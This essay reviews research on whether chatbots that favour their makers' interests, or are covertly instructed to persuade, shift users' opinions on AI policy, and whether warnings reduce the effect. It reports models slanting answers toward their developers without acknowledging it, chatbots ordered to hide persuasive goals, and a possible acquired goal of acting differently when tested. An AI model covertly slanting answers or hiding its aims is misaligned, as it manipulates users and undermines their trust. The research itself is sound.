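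*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared small open models at different stages of training by asking them which of two countries had behaved more justifiably in a dispute. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was roughly neutral about China after its initial training on text, but favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1 after post-training. Models from six of the seven developers moved towards the position associated with their maker's country or region. That count alone could be due to chance (p = 0.125), but a test that also used the size of each change was significant (p = 0.03).

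The same comparison could show whether a model learned to favour its maker from the internet or during post-training. It could not show whether the company had meant to teach it this, because both deliberate and accidental slants can arise in post-training. Other kinds of evidence would help to separate the three explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Deliberate design | Instructions, training examples or internal tests that reward the model for protecting the company |
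| By-product of training | The slant disappears when the company removes certain documents and retrains the model, although no document asked for the slant |
| Acquired goal | The model protects the company by varied means, in situations that training never covered, and does so less when it detects a test |

Most of this evidence is available only to the companies. Betley and colleagues consider it unlikely that Anthropic intended Claude's slant, because the company's own rules forbid it. They suggest that Claude may have picked up favourable attitudes from the document that explains Anthropic's mission and Claude's importance to the business. In many of their tests, models gave biased answers without acknowledging the bias in their reasoning. The models may have been unable to detect their own bias, so this was not necessarily concealment.

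### Whether an unannounced slant changes opinions

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, studied people who did not know that their chatbot had a political slant. They gave 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants used it to learn about two obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. About 81% began by asking what the subject was, so the conversations were closer to everyday use than a debate with an AI opponent would be.

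On policies that liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing, the conservative chatbot moved people in both parties to the right. The odds of a more conservative shift were about four times as high as with the neutral chatbot. The liberal chatbot had no additional effect on these policies, because the neutral one had already moved both parties to the left. Evidently, an explanation that seems balanced can move people who know little about a subject. Fisher and colleagues suggest that people were open to persuasion because party leaders had not told them which side to take. The same is true of most AI policy.

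In a second task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money among four services. They discussed their initial budget with the chatbot and then submitted a final version. The table shows the average change in each service's share of the budget, in percentage points, when the chatbot's slant opposed the participant's party.

| Participants and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
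|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Compared with the neutral chatbot, the changes for education and veterans were statistically significant among Democrats, and those for education and public safety were significant among Republicans.

The three chatbots used much the same rhetorical techniques but raised different considerations. The conservative one talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about vulnerable residents and a fairer society. A chatbot that described an AI bill mainly in terms of lost innovation and rarely mentioned safety would be using the same kind of framing.

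Only 54% of people who used a slanted chatbot noticed the slant, and those who noticed were not significantly less influenced. The groups were small, and people who notice bias may differ from those who don't, so this is weak evidence about whether warning people in advance would help.

The slants were also much heavier than those in the audits. The liberal and conservative chatbots had specific instructions for each topic and took a position on at least 94% of the questions in a standard political quiz, compared with 24% for the neutral chatbot. When Aldahoul and colleagues let models behave naturally, they found no detectable effect on users' opinions. Fisher and colleagues also measured opinions only straight after the conversation.

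### Slanted help with writing

People also use AI systems as writing assistants, which suggest the next few words or rewrite a draft. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them suggestions from a model set up to favour one side. These people's posts leaned towards the model's side, and so did their opinions in a survey afterwards. Later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found similar shifts on subjects such as the death penalty. The assistant had more influence than the same suggestions shown as plain text, so writing with it seems to have an effect beyond that of the arguments themselves. Fisher and colleagues nevertheless describe the early evidence on autocomplete as mixed, because another study found no influence.

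An assistant can change what others read even if its user's opinion stays the same. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. All nine introduced slants, for instance in favour of gun control and against atheism. The slant only partly matched the opinion a model gave when asked directly, so an audit that asks a model for its views could miss it.

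The researchers then worked out what might happen on a network where everyone reads posts that an AI has edited. In their model, each person repeatedly forms an opinion from two ingredients: the opinion she started with and the edited posts of the people she follows. Stubbornness, s, is the weight she gives to the first. The AI moves each post a fraction p of the way towards its own position, which lies a distance g from the public's average. If everyone is equally stubborn and equally influential, the public's average opinion eventually moves by:

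shift = (1 − s) × p × g ÷ (1 − (1 − p)(1 − s))

Suppose the public's average position on regulating AI is 50, the AI's is 20, and each AI edit moves a post 5% of the way towards the AI's position. A single edit then moves an average post by only 1.5 points.

| Weight people give to their original opinion | Eventual shift in average opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| 0.8 (firm opinions) | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 |
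| 0.2 (weak opinions) | 5.0 |

When people hold weak opinions, they absorb a slight slant from their friends' posts and pass it on in their own, which the AI slants again. The slant fades when opinions are firm, so there is a mathematical reason to expect a subtle slant to matter more on AI policy than on abortion. This depends on everyone's posts passing through the same AI and on nobody hearing opposing views elsewhere.

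Nobody has yet shown that a model's slant towards its maker changes what users think about AI policy. The audits measured only models' answers. The experiments measured users' opinions, but they tested slants that researchers had built in, on subjects other than AI policy. One of them, an eight-week experiment with a covertly slanted chatbot, concerned economic policy.

Researchers could test directly whether a slant moves users by letting people ask an ordinary chatbot about a real AI bill and giving a control group the same chatbot with its slant removed. The effect would probably be small. If 155 people are enough to detect a 9-point effect, then under the same assumptions researchers would need about 12,500 people to detect a 1-point effect.

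## Whether warnings about the persuader's interest reduce its effect

People usually discount claims from a source that has something to gain. If they do the same with AI, a company that used its own chatbot to argue against regulation would be at a disadvantage, since the maker's name is usually on the product. Fisher and colleagues could only compare people who noticed a chatbot's slant with people who didn't. Six papers published in 2026 provide better evidence, because the researchers decided who received a warning, usually at random. None of the researchers examined opinions on AI regulation separately.

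### Warnings about political bias

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions discussed a misconception with ChatGPT for three rounds in December 2025 and January 2026. One of the six was that every job an immigrant takes leaves one fewer for citizens. ChatGPT was instructed to persuade participants of the view most economists hold, without making anything up.

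Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw only a waiting screen. A second group read that AI systems can be biased even though developers try to prevent it. Another group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The last group read a similar warning with details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated to Joe Biden's campaign, while Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

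The warning with the details about Altman reduced the change in opinion by 28%, from 1.20 to 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The shorter partisan warning reduced it by 23%. Both worked significantly better than the general notice about bias. Warned participants stayed interested in the conversation, and those who had read about Altman wrote and argued more than the control group.

These warnings gave people a political party to defend, but a warning that OpenAI would lose money under a proposed law would not, because half of Americans side with neither party on AI policy. Such a warning might have less effect as a result, or it might have more because it seems less partisan.

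### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) told some participants exactly what their chatbot was trying to do. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with a model that argued for one of 60 policies on which Hackenburg and colleagues had found relatively large effects. Everyone used the same chatbot, and the researchers introduced every conversation as outreach from a campaign for the policy.

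| What people saw | Average change in support, in points |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label gave people almost no new information, since 98–99% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI. People shown the instructions learned which position the chatbot would argue for, that it would use facts and evidence to persuade them, and that it had orders to hide this goal. The experiment can't show which of these mattered most. The order to hide the goal could put people off more than the goal itself, and a real company would be unlikely to write such an order where users could see it.

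People who saw the instructions also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. A company that users caught slanting its chatbot might therefore face disapproval and support for penalties, as well as failing to persuade, particularly if the subject was its own regulation.

### A general warning

Companies rarely publish a chatbot's full instructions, and an accidental slant would not appear in them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning that requires no knowledge of a particular chatbot's instructions or slant. In about 60 words, it explained that LLMs can have motives other than accuracy, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

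In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Across both, warnings reduced the change in people's answers by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). The reduction was about 2 points on a 0–100 scale in the first experiment and 3 in the second, where the effect of the general warning alone was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053).

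Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would argue for. This made no significant further difference, but a rough calculation from the published figures gives an interval of about 3 points either way, so the extra detail could have doubled the effect of the general warning or cancelled it.

The true reduction in persuasion may be larger than 48%. The AI mostly argued against people's starting positions, and extreme answers tend to be less extreme when people are asked again, so some of the measured change may not be persuasion. Suppose answers moved 8 points without a warning and 4 with one, but 2 points of each change would have occurred after any conversation. The warning then reduced persuasion from 6 points to 2, which is a reduction of two-thirds rather than half. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who held a misconception and had no control group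 that discussed another topic, so their 28% could also be an underestimate.

### A bank's chatbot

The clearest evidence against disclosure comes from an experiment in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026). Participants decided how much of a regular income to invest, then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units and 3%. For someone who invested 50 units at a time, the first fund was better whatever the market did, because (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 is more than (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7. For someone who invested 100, the second was better. Participants' pay depended on their choice, but few people would do this calculation in their heads.

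One group of investors consulted a chatbot with no stated interest. A second group consulted a chatbot provided by their "bank" and learned that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which fund the investor chose. A third group consulted a person who they knew would earn a commission. Each adviser promoted a randomly chosen fund.

| Adviser | Investors who chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Investors who chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Difference in percentage points |
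|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated interest | 87% | 34% | 53 |
| Bank's chatbot | 90% | 35% | 55 |
| Person with a commission | 80% | 49% | 31 |

With no advice, 64% chose the better fund. Greubel and colleagues expected the bank's interest to make investors sceptical, but its chatbot had as much influence as the neutral one. Combining the published standard errors suggests that the disclosure removed at most about 7 of the 53 points.

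Investors knew that both the bank and the human advisers had an interest, but the humans had less influence than the AI. People may be more suspicious of a person who earns a commission than of a machine whose owner earns one. The humans may also have argued less well, as an AI's ratings of the transcripts suggest. Every human adviser earned a commission, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

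### Sponsored books and conspiracy theories

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to keep. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the catalogue to be sponsored. When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people picked one. When it actively promoted them, 61.2% did. Another group read beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a label on every sponsored book. In that group, 55.5% picked a sponsored book, and the difference from the 61.2% who did so without a warning or labels could be due to chance.

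Many people seem to have ignored the labels. Even in the group with labels, participants' average accuracy was only 35% when they had to say whether the system had favoured any products and which. Afterwards, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and again let people swap their book for a dollar. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all the groups where the chatbot had promoted books, including the one that had seen the labels. Most people who had kept their book the first time kept it again, so the later disclosure undid little of the persuasion.

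Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had an AI argue against it. Participants were confident in their theories, rating them at 82 out of 100 on average. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. Belief fell by 9.1 points among 132 people who had learned in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. The two reductions were not detectably different.

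The comparison could reliably detect only a difference of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the total effect. If the announcement had cut persuasion by 28%, as the partisan warning about ChatGPT did, the experiment would probably have missed it. A much larger analysis in the same paper suggests that trust matters a little. Across 2,594 people in three experiments, the AI's effect was 2.1 points larger for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI.

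### Arguing back

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) offers a reason why people might make less allowance for an AI's interest than for a person's. In its studies, people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who disagreed. Some believed the partner was another participant and others believed it was an AI, but an LLM wrote all the replies. People argued less and were more persuaded when they thought they were talking to an AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many thought its position was fixed, so arguing with it seemed pointless.

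This may not hold on every subject. Costello and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by similar amounts whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. But if Tomaino is right about matters of opinion, a warning could work by giving people a reason to argue again. The partisan warnings about ChatGPT made people argue more, and people who saw the British chatbot's instructions reported more counterarguing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured counterarguing only after people had given their final opinion, so some people may have remembered objecting because they had not changed their minds.

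People also need to know some counterarguments to argue back. Many can list arguments about AI, as the chatroom experiment on healthcare found, but few could name the drawbacks of a particular clause in a bill. In the ChatGPT experiment, though, the warnings worked about as well for people who said they knew little about the topic as for those who said they knew a lot.

### Why the results differ

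The table shows what share of the AI's effect each warning removed. A negative number means the AI had more influence with the warning. The figures in the first, fourth, fifth and sixth rows are rough calculations that ignore uncertainty about the effect without a warning.

| Experiment | What people learned beforehand | Subject | Share of the effect removed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
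| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot's instructions | Policy | 54% | 35% to 73% |
| Orchinik and Rand | LLMs can be biased and have motives | Politics | 48% | 37% to 60% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT leans towards the other party | Economic misconceptions | 28% | 16% to 40% |
| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot will promote labelled products | Books | 17% | −3% to 36% |
| Costello and colleagues | The AI will try to change your mind | Conspiracy theories | 16% | −23% to 56% |
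| Greubel and colleagues | The bank has an interest in your choice | Fund fees | −4% | −21% to 14% |

Much of the apparent disagreement between the studies comes from imprecise estimates. The results on books and conspiracy theories are compatible both with warnings having no effect and with warnings reducing persuasion by a quarter or more. Only the bank experiment conflicts with the studies in which warnings worked.

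The content of the disclosure explains that conflict better than its timing, because everyone in the table who received a warning received it before the conversation. Investors learned that the bank had a stake, but not which fund would earn it the bonus or that the chatbot had instructions to promote one. They could have guessed that the bank would profit from whatever its chatbot recommended, but nothing prompted them to. The British experiment on policies is consistent with this. Everyone in it knew that a campaign for the policy was behind the chatbot, and those who knew nothing more still moved 12.6 points. Persuasion halved only when people also learned the chatbot's instructions.

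The effect of a warning probably also depends on the subject. Someone who suspects a chatbot of giving only one side of the debate over denser housing can try to think of the other side. An investor who suspects it of misleading her about fees still has to work out which fund is cheaper, and may decide that even biased advice is better than her own guess. A reader who knows that a novel is sponsored may want it anyway. AI policy is more like housing than fund fees because it has arguments on both sides, although some technical questions about it would be as hard for most people as comparing funds.

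It's less clear whether warnings protect weakly held opinions. In the earlier Bayesian example, a conversation with a weight of 4 moves Ana, who has a weak belief, by 15 points and Ben, who has a firm one, by 3. Suppose a warning lowers that weight to 2.25 for both. Ana then moves 10.8 points (28% less) and Ben moves 1.8 (41% less). The same distrust protects firm opinions more in proportion, because someone with little other evidence still relies on a source she only half trusts.

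None of these experiments tests that prediction directly. The conspiracy believers held the firmest views of any group, and announcing the AI's aim made little difference to them. But that estimate is too imprecise to count against the model. Among the British participants, the effect of seeing the instructions did not detectably depend on how far people supported the policy beforehand, but this measures the direction of their opinion rather than how firmly they held it.

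Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about an AI bill is in much the same position as the bank's customers. She can work out that the chatbot's maker has an interest in the answer, but she isn't told which side that interest favours or whether it has affected what she is reading. A general warning is the most promising remedy because it doesn't require anyone to identify the slant first. In the experiments, however, people read the warning just before talking to a chatbot that argued hard for one side. The chatbots in the audits favour their makers only slightly, so a warned user might find nothing to object to, and people may soon stop reading a notice that appears above every conversation.

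### When the chatbot is right

A warning can also stop people from learning something true. In the ChatGPT experiment, the model was correcting mistakes, so participants who resisted it kept their false beliefs. Among participants who had firmly believed a misconception, 34% of the control group abandoned it completely, compared with 22% of those who read the strongest warning. That warning also lowered trust in AI chatbots and made people less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. The general warning that Orchinik and Rand tested did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI.

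The bank experiment allows a rough estimate of how much people lose when a warning leads them to ignore a chatbot. If the bank's chatbot promoted the better fund half the time, about 63% of its users would choose well, almost the same as the 64% who did so with no advice. A warning that made everyone ignore the chatbot would then leave users no worse off on average. If the chatbot was right three times out of four, about 76% would choose well, and the same warning would reduce that share by 12 percentage points.

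A warning can also be a form of persuasion. Democrats and Republicans in the ChatGPT experiment read opposite accounts of the same model. Both accounts contained only factual information, and each reduced the model's influence on the people who read it. A politician could use the same method to discredit a chatbot that accurately described the risks of AI, and an AI company could warn its users about a critic's funding. Ideally a warning would make people better at telling good arguments from bad ones, but these experiments measured how far opinions moved, not whether people got better at this.

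### What European law requires

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act is relevant to chatbots that try to change people's minds. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that harmfully exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

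A chatbot that mildly favoured its maker's position on a bill would probably not break this rule. Its answers might contain no false statements, and it is doubtful whether an unintended slant counts as a manipulative technique. A regulator would also have to show significant harm, which is difficult when the result is a slight change in opinion about a bill. The case would be stronger against a company that secretly ordered its chatbot to mislead voters before a referendum, but the regulator would still have to prove the harm.

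Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to let people know when they are interacting with an AI system. A chatbot with a clear AI label could meet this duty while arguing for its maker's interests in every answer. A label of this kind made no difference to the British participants.

The EU's separate regulation on political advertising is more relevant because it requires advertisers to label political advertisements, name the sponsor and, if they used personal data to choose the recipients, explain how. According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, the regulation does not govern AI chatbots, but lawmakers could apply the same principle to them by requiring companies to disclose what a chatbot is meant to achieve. They want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit, since a company could misreport its aims. Even an honest disclosure would reveal only a slant the company knew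 about. If training had accidentally made a model favour its maker, the company could truthfully declare that it had no such aim, and users might then trust the chatbot more.

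## Whether the effects survive outside experiments

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to discuss an assigned subject. Ordinary chatbot users pick their own subjects, and many will never mention the law that a chatbot's maker cares about. A November 2026 field experiment came closer to ordinary use by letting people use a chatbot for two months.

### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

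*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

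Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If opinions followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations could change at most about 14% of people's answers. Because 21 points is more than that, many participants probably started close to the line between yes and no.

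The covert effect may have been zero. If the groups were equal in size and people's earlier answers explained half of the variation in their later ones, the margin of error would be about 0.06 standard deviations either way. Even the top of that range is only about a quarter of the effect of one open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

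### Rare exposure or weak persuasion

The 0.034 figure is an average over everyone who had the covert chatbot, including anyone who never brought up the policy. It could be small because few people saw the arguments, or because the arguments had little effect on those who did.

If a covert conversation persuades as well as an open one and the effect never fades, about 9% of users would need to have had a covert conversation (0.034 ÷ 0.36 = 0.094). If people instead lose 60% of the effect each month, roughly as in the British experiments, and the conversations are spread evenly over the eight weeks, about half of the effect would survive to the end on average. About 20% of users would then need to have had one. At the other extreme, every user would have discussed the policy once, and covert arguments would be only a tenth to a fifth as persuasive as open ones.

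Other experiments suggest that secrecy did not cause the covert chatbot's weak effect. Salvi and colleagues found that when people used a chatbot to choose a book, unannounced promotion more than doubled the share who picked a sponsored one. Fisher and colleagues shifted opinions on obscure policies with a biased chatbot, and nearly half of users did not notice the bias. In both cases, users were consulting the chatbot about the subject on which it was biased.

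A chatbot has much less room to persuade in a passing mention. Someone who asks why groceries cost more might get two sentences on an economic policy before moving on to a recipe, and a chatbot that kept returning to the policy would make its intent to persuade obvious. So exposure was probably rare and shallow. Having the chatbot raise the topic with a randomly chosen half of its users would be a better test than comparing users who raised it often with users who never did, because those two groups differ in their interest in the topic.

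If the effects are limited because the subject rarely comes up, a company that wants to influence its users could make its chatbot raise it. If they are limited because the arguments have to be weak to stay inconspicuous, the company could strengthen them only by taking a greater risk of being caught.

### Would AI policy come up more often?

Chatbot users have an example of AI in front of them, so they have more reason to ask about AI than about most political subjects. A user may ask whether the chatbot keeps her conversations, whether AI will replace her at work, or whether a story about rogue agents is true. The chatbot could mention regulation in its answer to any of these questions.

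Economic policy can also come up in conversations with AI systems, since people ask about prices, taxes and mortgages, and far more people name the economy than AI as the country's main problem. AI in general probably comes up in more conversations than any single economic policy, but a particular bill on AI companies' legal liability probably comes up in fewer.

The people who ask about such a bill are also unlikely to be the easiest to persuade. They resemble Converse's issue public, with enough interest to have formed a view. Someone who has never thought about liability for AI companies has a weaker opinion but no reason to ask. Low salience therefore makes people easier for a covert persuader to influence but harder to reach, as in Zaller's trade-off between receiving a message and accepting it.

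The trade-off weakens when an event prompts uninterested people to look for information. A voter who finds an unfamiliar measure on her ballot may ask a chatbot about it the night before she votes. She has no settled opinion, she has raised the subject herself, and the effect of the answer has little time to fade. A covert slant would be most likely to change opinions in cases like this, and an eight-week average could easily hide the effect.

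### Getting voters to talk to a political chatbot

A campaign that doesn't own a popular chatbot has to find people willing to talk to one. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what this would cost in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In their survey experiments, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos. Support for letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state tuition was still about 5 percentage points higher five weeks after a persuasive conversation or video.

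They then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat with an AI, first for nothing and later for a dollar. They also estimated the cost of recruiting through Prolific. To calculate the cost per vote, they assumed that 5% of conversations would win a lasting supporter.

| How people were recruited | Cost per conversation | Estimated cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
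| Meta advertisement, $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The Meta figures include anyone who wrote at least one statement to the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid offer, only 73 (0.9%) wrote two or more. Counting only those people would raise the cost per vote from $53 to about $73. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the same advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations of at least two statements and 57,000 votes. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that reached all of them would gain about 5,500 votes.

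Chen and colleagues estimated that ordinary video advertisements cost $100 per vote, more than chatbots, but they assumed that videos would keep only 1% of their experimental effect in the real world and that chatbots would keep 100%. Twelve academics and campaign practitioners had estimated the figure for videos, and their median answer was about 14%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer because campaign effects are often minimal and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. With the median answer, video advertisements would cost about $7 per vote, and chatbots would be roughly seven to ten times as expensive.

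The chatbots' effect would probably shrink too. People who came from Meta engaged less with the chatbot than Prolific participants did. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, adds that participants may have considered the AI neutral because it was part of a scientific study, an advantage that a campaign's chatbot would lack. In their later experiments, Chen and colleagues found that newer models were more persuasive than campaign videos. That makes each conversation more valuable, but 99% of people scroll past the invitation to have one.

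Campaigns in the 2026 midterms also struggled to get voters to engage. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes them experimenting with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that one campaign got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Of those who replied, 10–20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand voters targeted.

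### From opinions to action

Even people who do talk to a chatbot may change their opinion without acting on it. Hackenburg and colleagues examined this in experiments with 14,779 British adults (17,950 responses) in September 2025 and March 2026. Without revealing their aim, AI models spent about seven minutes trying to get people to sign real petitions on causes ranging from protecting trees to proportional representation.

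The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. People also gave an extra £0.08 of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition in the first experiment, and were 6.1 percentage points more likely to direct a small charity payment to it in the second. In a separate study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

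Across versions of the AI, effects on attitudes had little correlation with effects on signing. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Because these figures compare versions of the AI, they do not show whether a person who changed her mind was more likely to sign.

These estimates are also imprecise because there are so few versions to compare. A rough calculation gives intervals from about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first experiment and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a fairly strong relationship is possible. The instruction to provide information about the issue gives better evidence that attitudes and action respond to different things. In the first experiment, it raised support for a petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but both raised signing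 by about the same amount. In the second, telling the model to help people plan when, where and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, compared with 16.2 for providing information. Letting the model choose among all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

In the first experiment, people signed petitions even on issues that few people rank highly. Most of the eight petitions were of this kind, and the effects were fairly consistent across all of them. One opposed facial recognition, which is close to AI policy. But the participants had just spent several minutes on the subject and had the petition in front of them. To base her vote on AI policy, someone like Ruth would have to remember the issue months later and put it ahead of the cost of living.

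The AI mainly mobilised people who already supported the cause, so a company that opposes regulation would have few people to mobilise. Only 9% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they opposed independent safety standards. The company could still ask that minority to write to their representatives, who might take a few thousand letters on an obscure bill seriously.

However, a company that wants a bill to fail may not need anyone to act. It benefits if the bill's many lukewarm supporters stay quiet, as most will on a low-salience issue, and making them slightly less enthusiastic could help keep them quiet. Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether AI could get people to act, so its ability to talk them out of acting, which would be most useful to such a company, remains untested.

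### The argument from attention

Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that researchers have focused on how persuasive messages are, when how many people see them matters more. A widely seen message often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as a typical one, but a very persuasive message is rarely that many times as persuasive as an average one. An ordinary message with a huge audience will therefore usually change more minds than a very persuasive one that few people see. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, considers it unclear whether people would choose to have the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best.

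Simon also treats attention as a bottleneck, and adds that changing a view someone already holds is even harder than getting their attention. Changing minds may be easier than usual on AI policy, because many people have no settled view of particular bills, but getting their attention is probably harder, because they aren't interested.

Tadepalli argues that if AI were changing minds on a large scale, there should be signs of it by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms. Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost badly. If there had been a late swing towards them, the polls should have underestimated Republicans, but in key races they underestimated Democrats by about four points. Foreign influence operations have done no better. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on them scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far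 they spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

One of Tadepalli's examples is about AI policy. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts that argued against export controls and for letting Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that posts from unknown accounts changed anyone's mind, which is plausible, but nobody measured the posts' effect.

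The election evidence is weaker than it looks. AI-generated advertisements test whether AI can make videos cheaply, not whether talking to an AI changes votes. Polls also go wrong for many reasons, so AI could have moved voters half a point towards Republicans while a larger polling error in the other direction hid the effect. The low reply rates are better evidence because they directly measure the obstacle of getting people to respond.

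Tadepalli also suspects that people who agree to take part in these experiments don't hold their beliefs very strongly. If so, the public would move less on abortion or guns than the experiments suggest. The difference would be smaller on AI policy, where the rest of the public may have equally weak views.

The argument from attention applies best to outsiders who have to interrupt people. A company with a popular chatbot already has its users' attention, because they choose to open the chatbot and read what it writes, but the company has few occasions to talk to them about policy. The newsletter essay *Believe Me* warns that people may not know whether their source of information is an honest broker, though it doesn't expect chatbots to "debate us to death".

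### How many opinions would change

Reach and persuasiveness can be combined in a simple calculation:

change in public opinion = share of the public reached × effect on each person reached × share of the effect left at the vote

The table describes a hypothetical country of 200 million adults, half of whom use the chatbot of a company that opposes a bill. The effect is the percentage of people reached who switch to opposing the bill, minus the percentage who switch the other way, and 40% of it remains by the time of the vote. All the numbers in the table are invented except the 0.9% response rate to the advertisements in the last row, which Chen and colleagues recorded.

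| What happens | People reached | Effect in percentage points | Net opponents gained by the vote | Change across all adults, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot slants its answers when users ask about the bill | 5 million | 2 | 40,000 | 0.02 |
| The same, but the bill is in the news every day | 30 million | 2 | 240,000 | 0.12 |
| The chatbot raises the bill with every user | 100 million | 2 | 800,000 | 0.40 |
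| Advertisements invite every adult to an openly persuasive chat | 1.8 million | 10 | 72,000 | 0.04 |

The open chat is five times as persuasive as a slanted answer, but the chatbot that raises the bill with everyone changes 11 times as many minds. That chatbot would also be much easier to catch, since millions of people would see it bring up legislation without being asked. The method in the first row would be less noticeable, but it changes very little.

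The eight-week experiment gives a less hypothetical figure, because its 1-point effect is already an average that includes people who never raised the topic. Applied to 100 million users, it would mean a million changed opinions, or 0.5 points across the whole public. This is the strongest reason not to find the result reassuring, since a company can reach all its users at almost no extra cost. But the true effect may have been zero. The chatbot also had instructions to argue against its users' views, whereas the audits of everyday chatbots found only slight favouritism towards their makers.

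Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, and note that shifts of this size can matter a great deal in a tight race. A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so a shift of 0.4 points would reverse any result with a margin under 0.8 points. The majority for AI safety standards is too large for any shift in the table to reduce it noticeably. The risk of a reversal is greater in a ballot measure on a narrow proposal, or in a legislator's race where AI is a prominent issue.

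Effects this small would be very hard to detect. A pollster would need about 245,000 people in each of two polls to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.4 points on an evenly divided question. The company could do better by giving different versions of its chatbot to different users and comparing their later answers, but outsiders would need its cooperation to do the same. If AI persuasion isn't visible in election results, that is therefore good evidence against large effects but almost no evidence against small ones. Small effects are also less useful because politicians who follow the polls can't respond to a change that the polls don't show.

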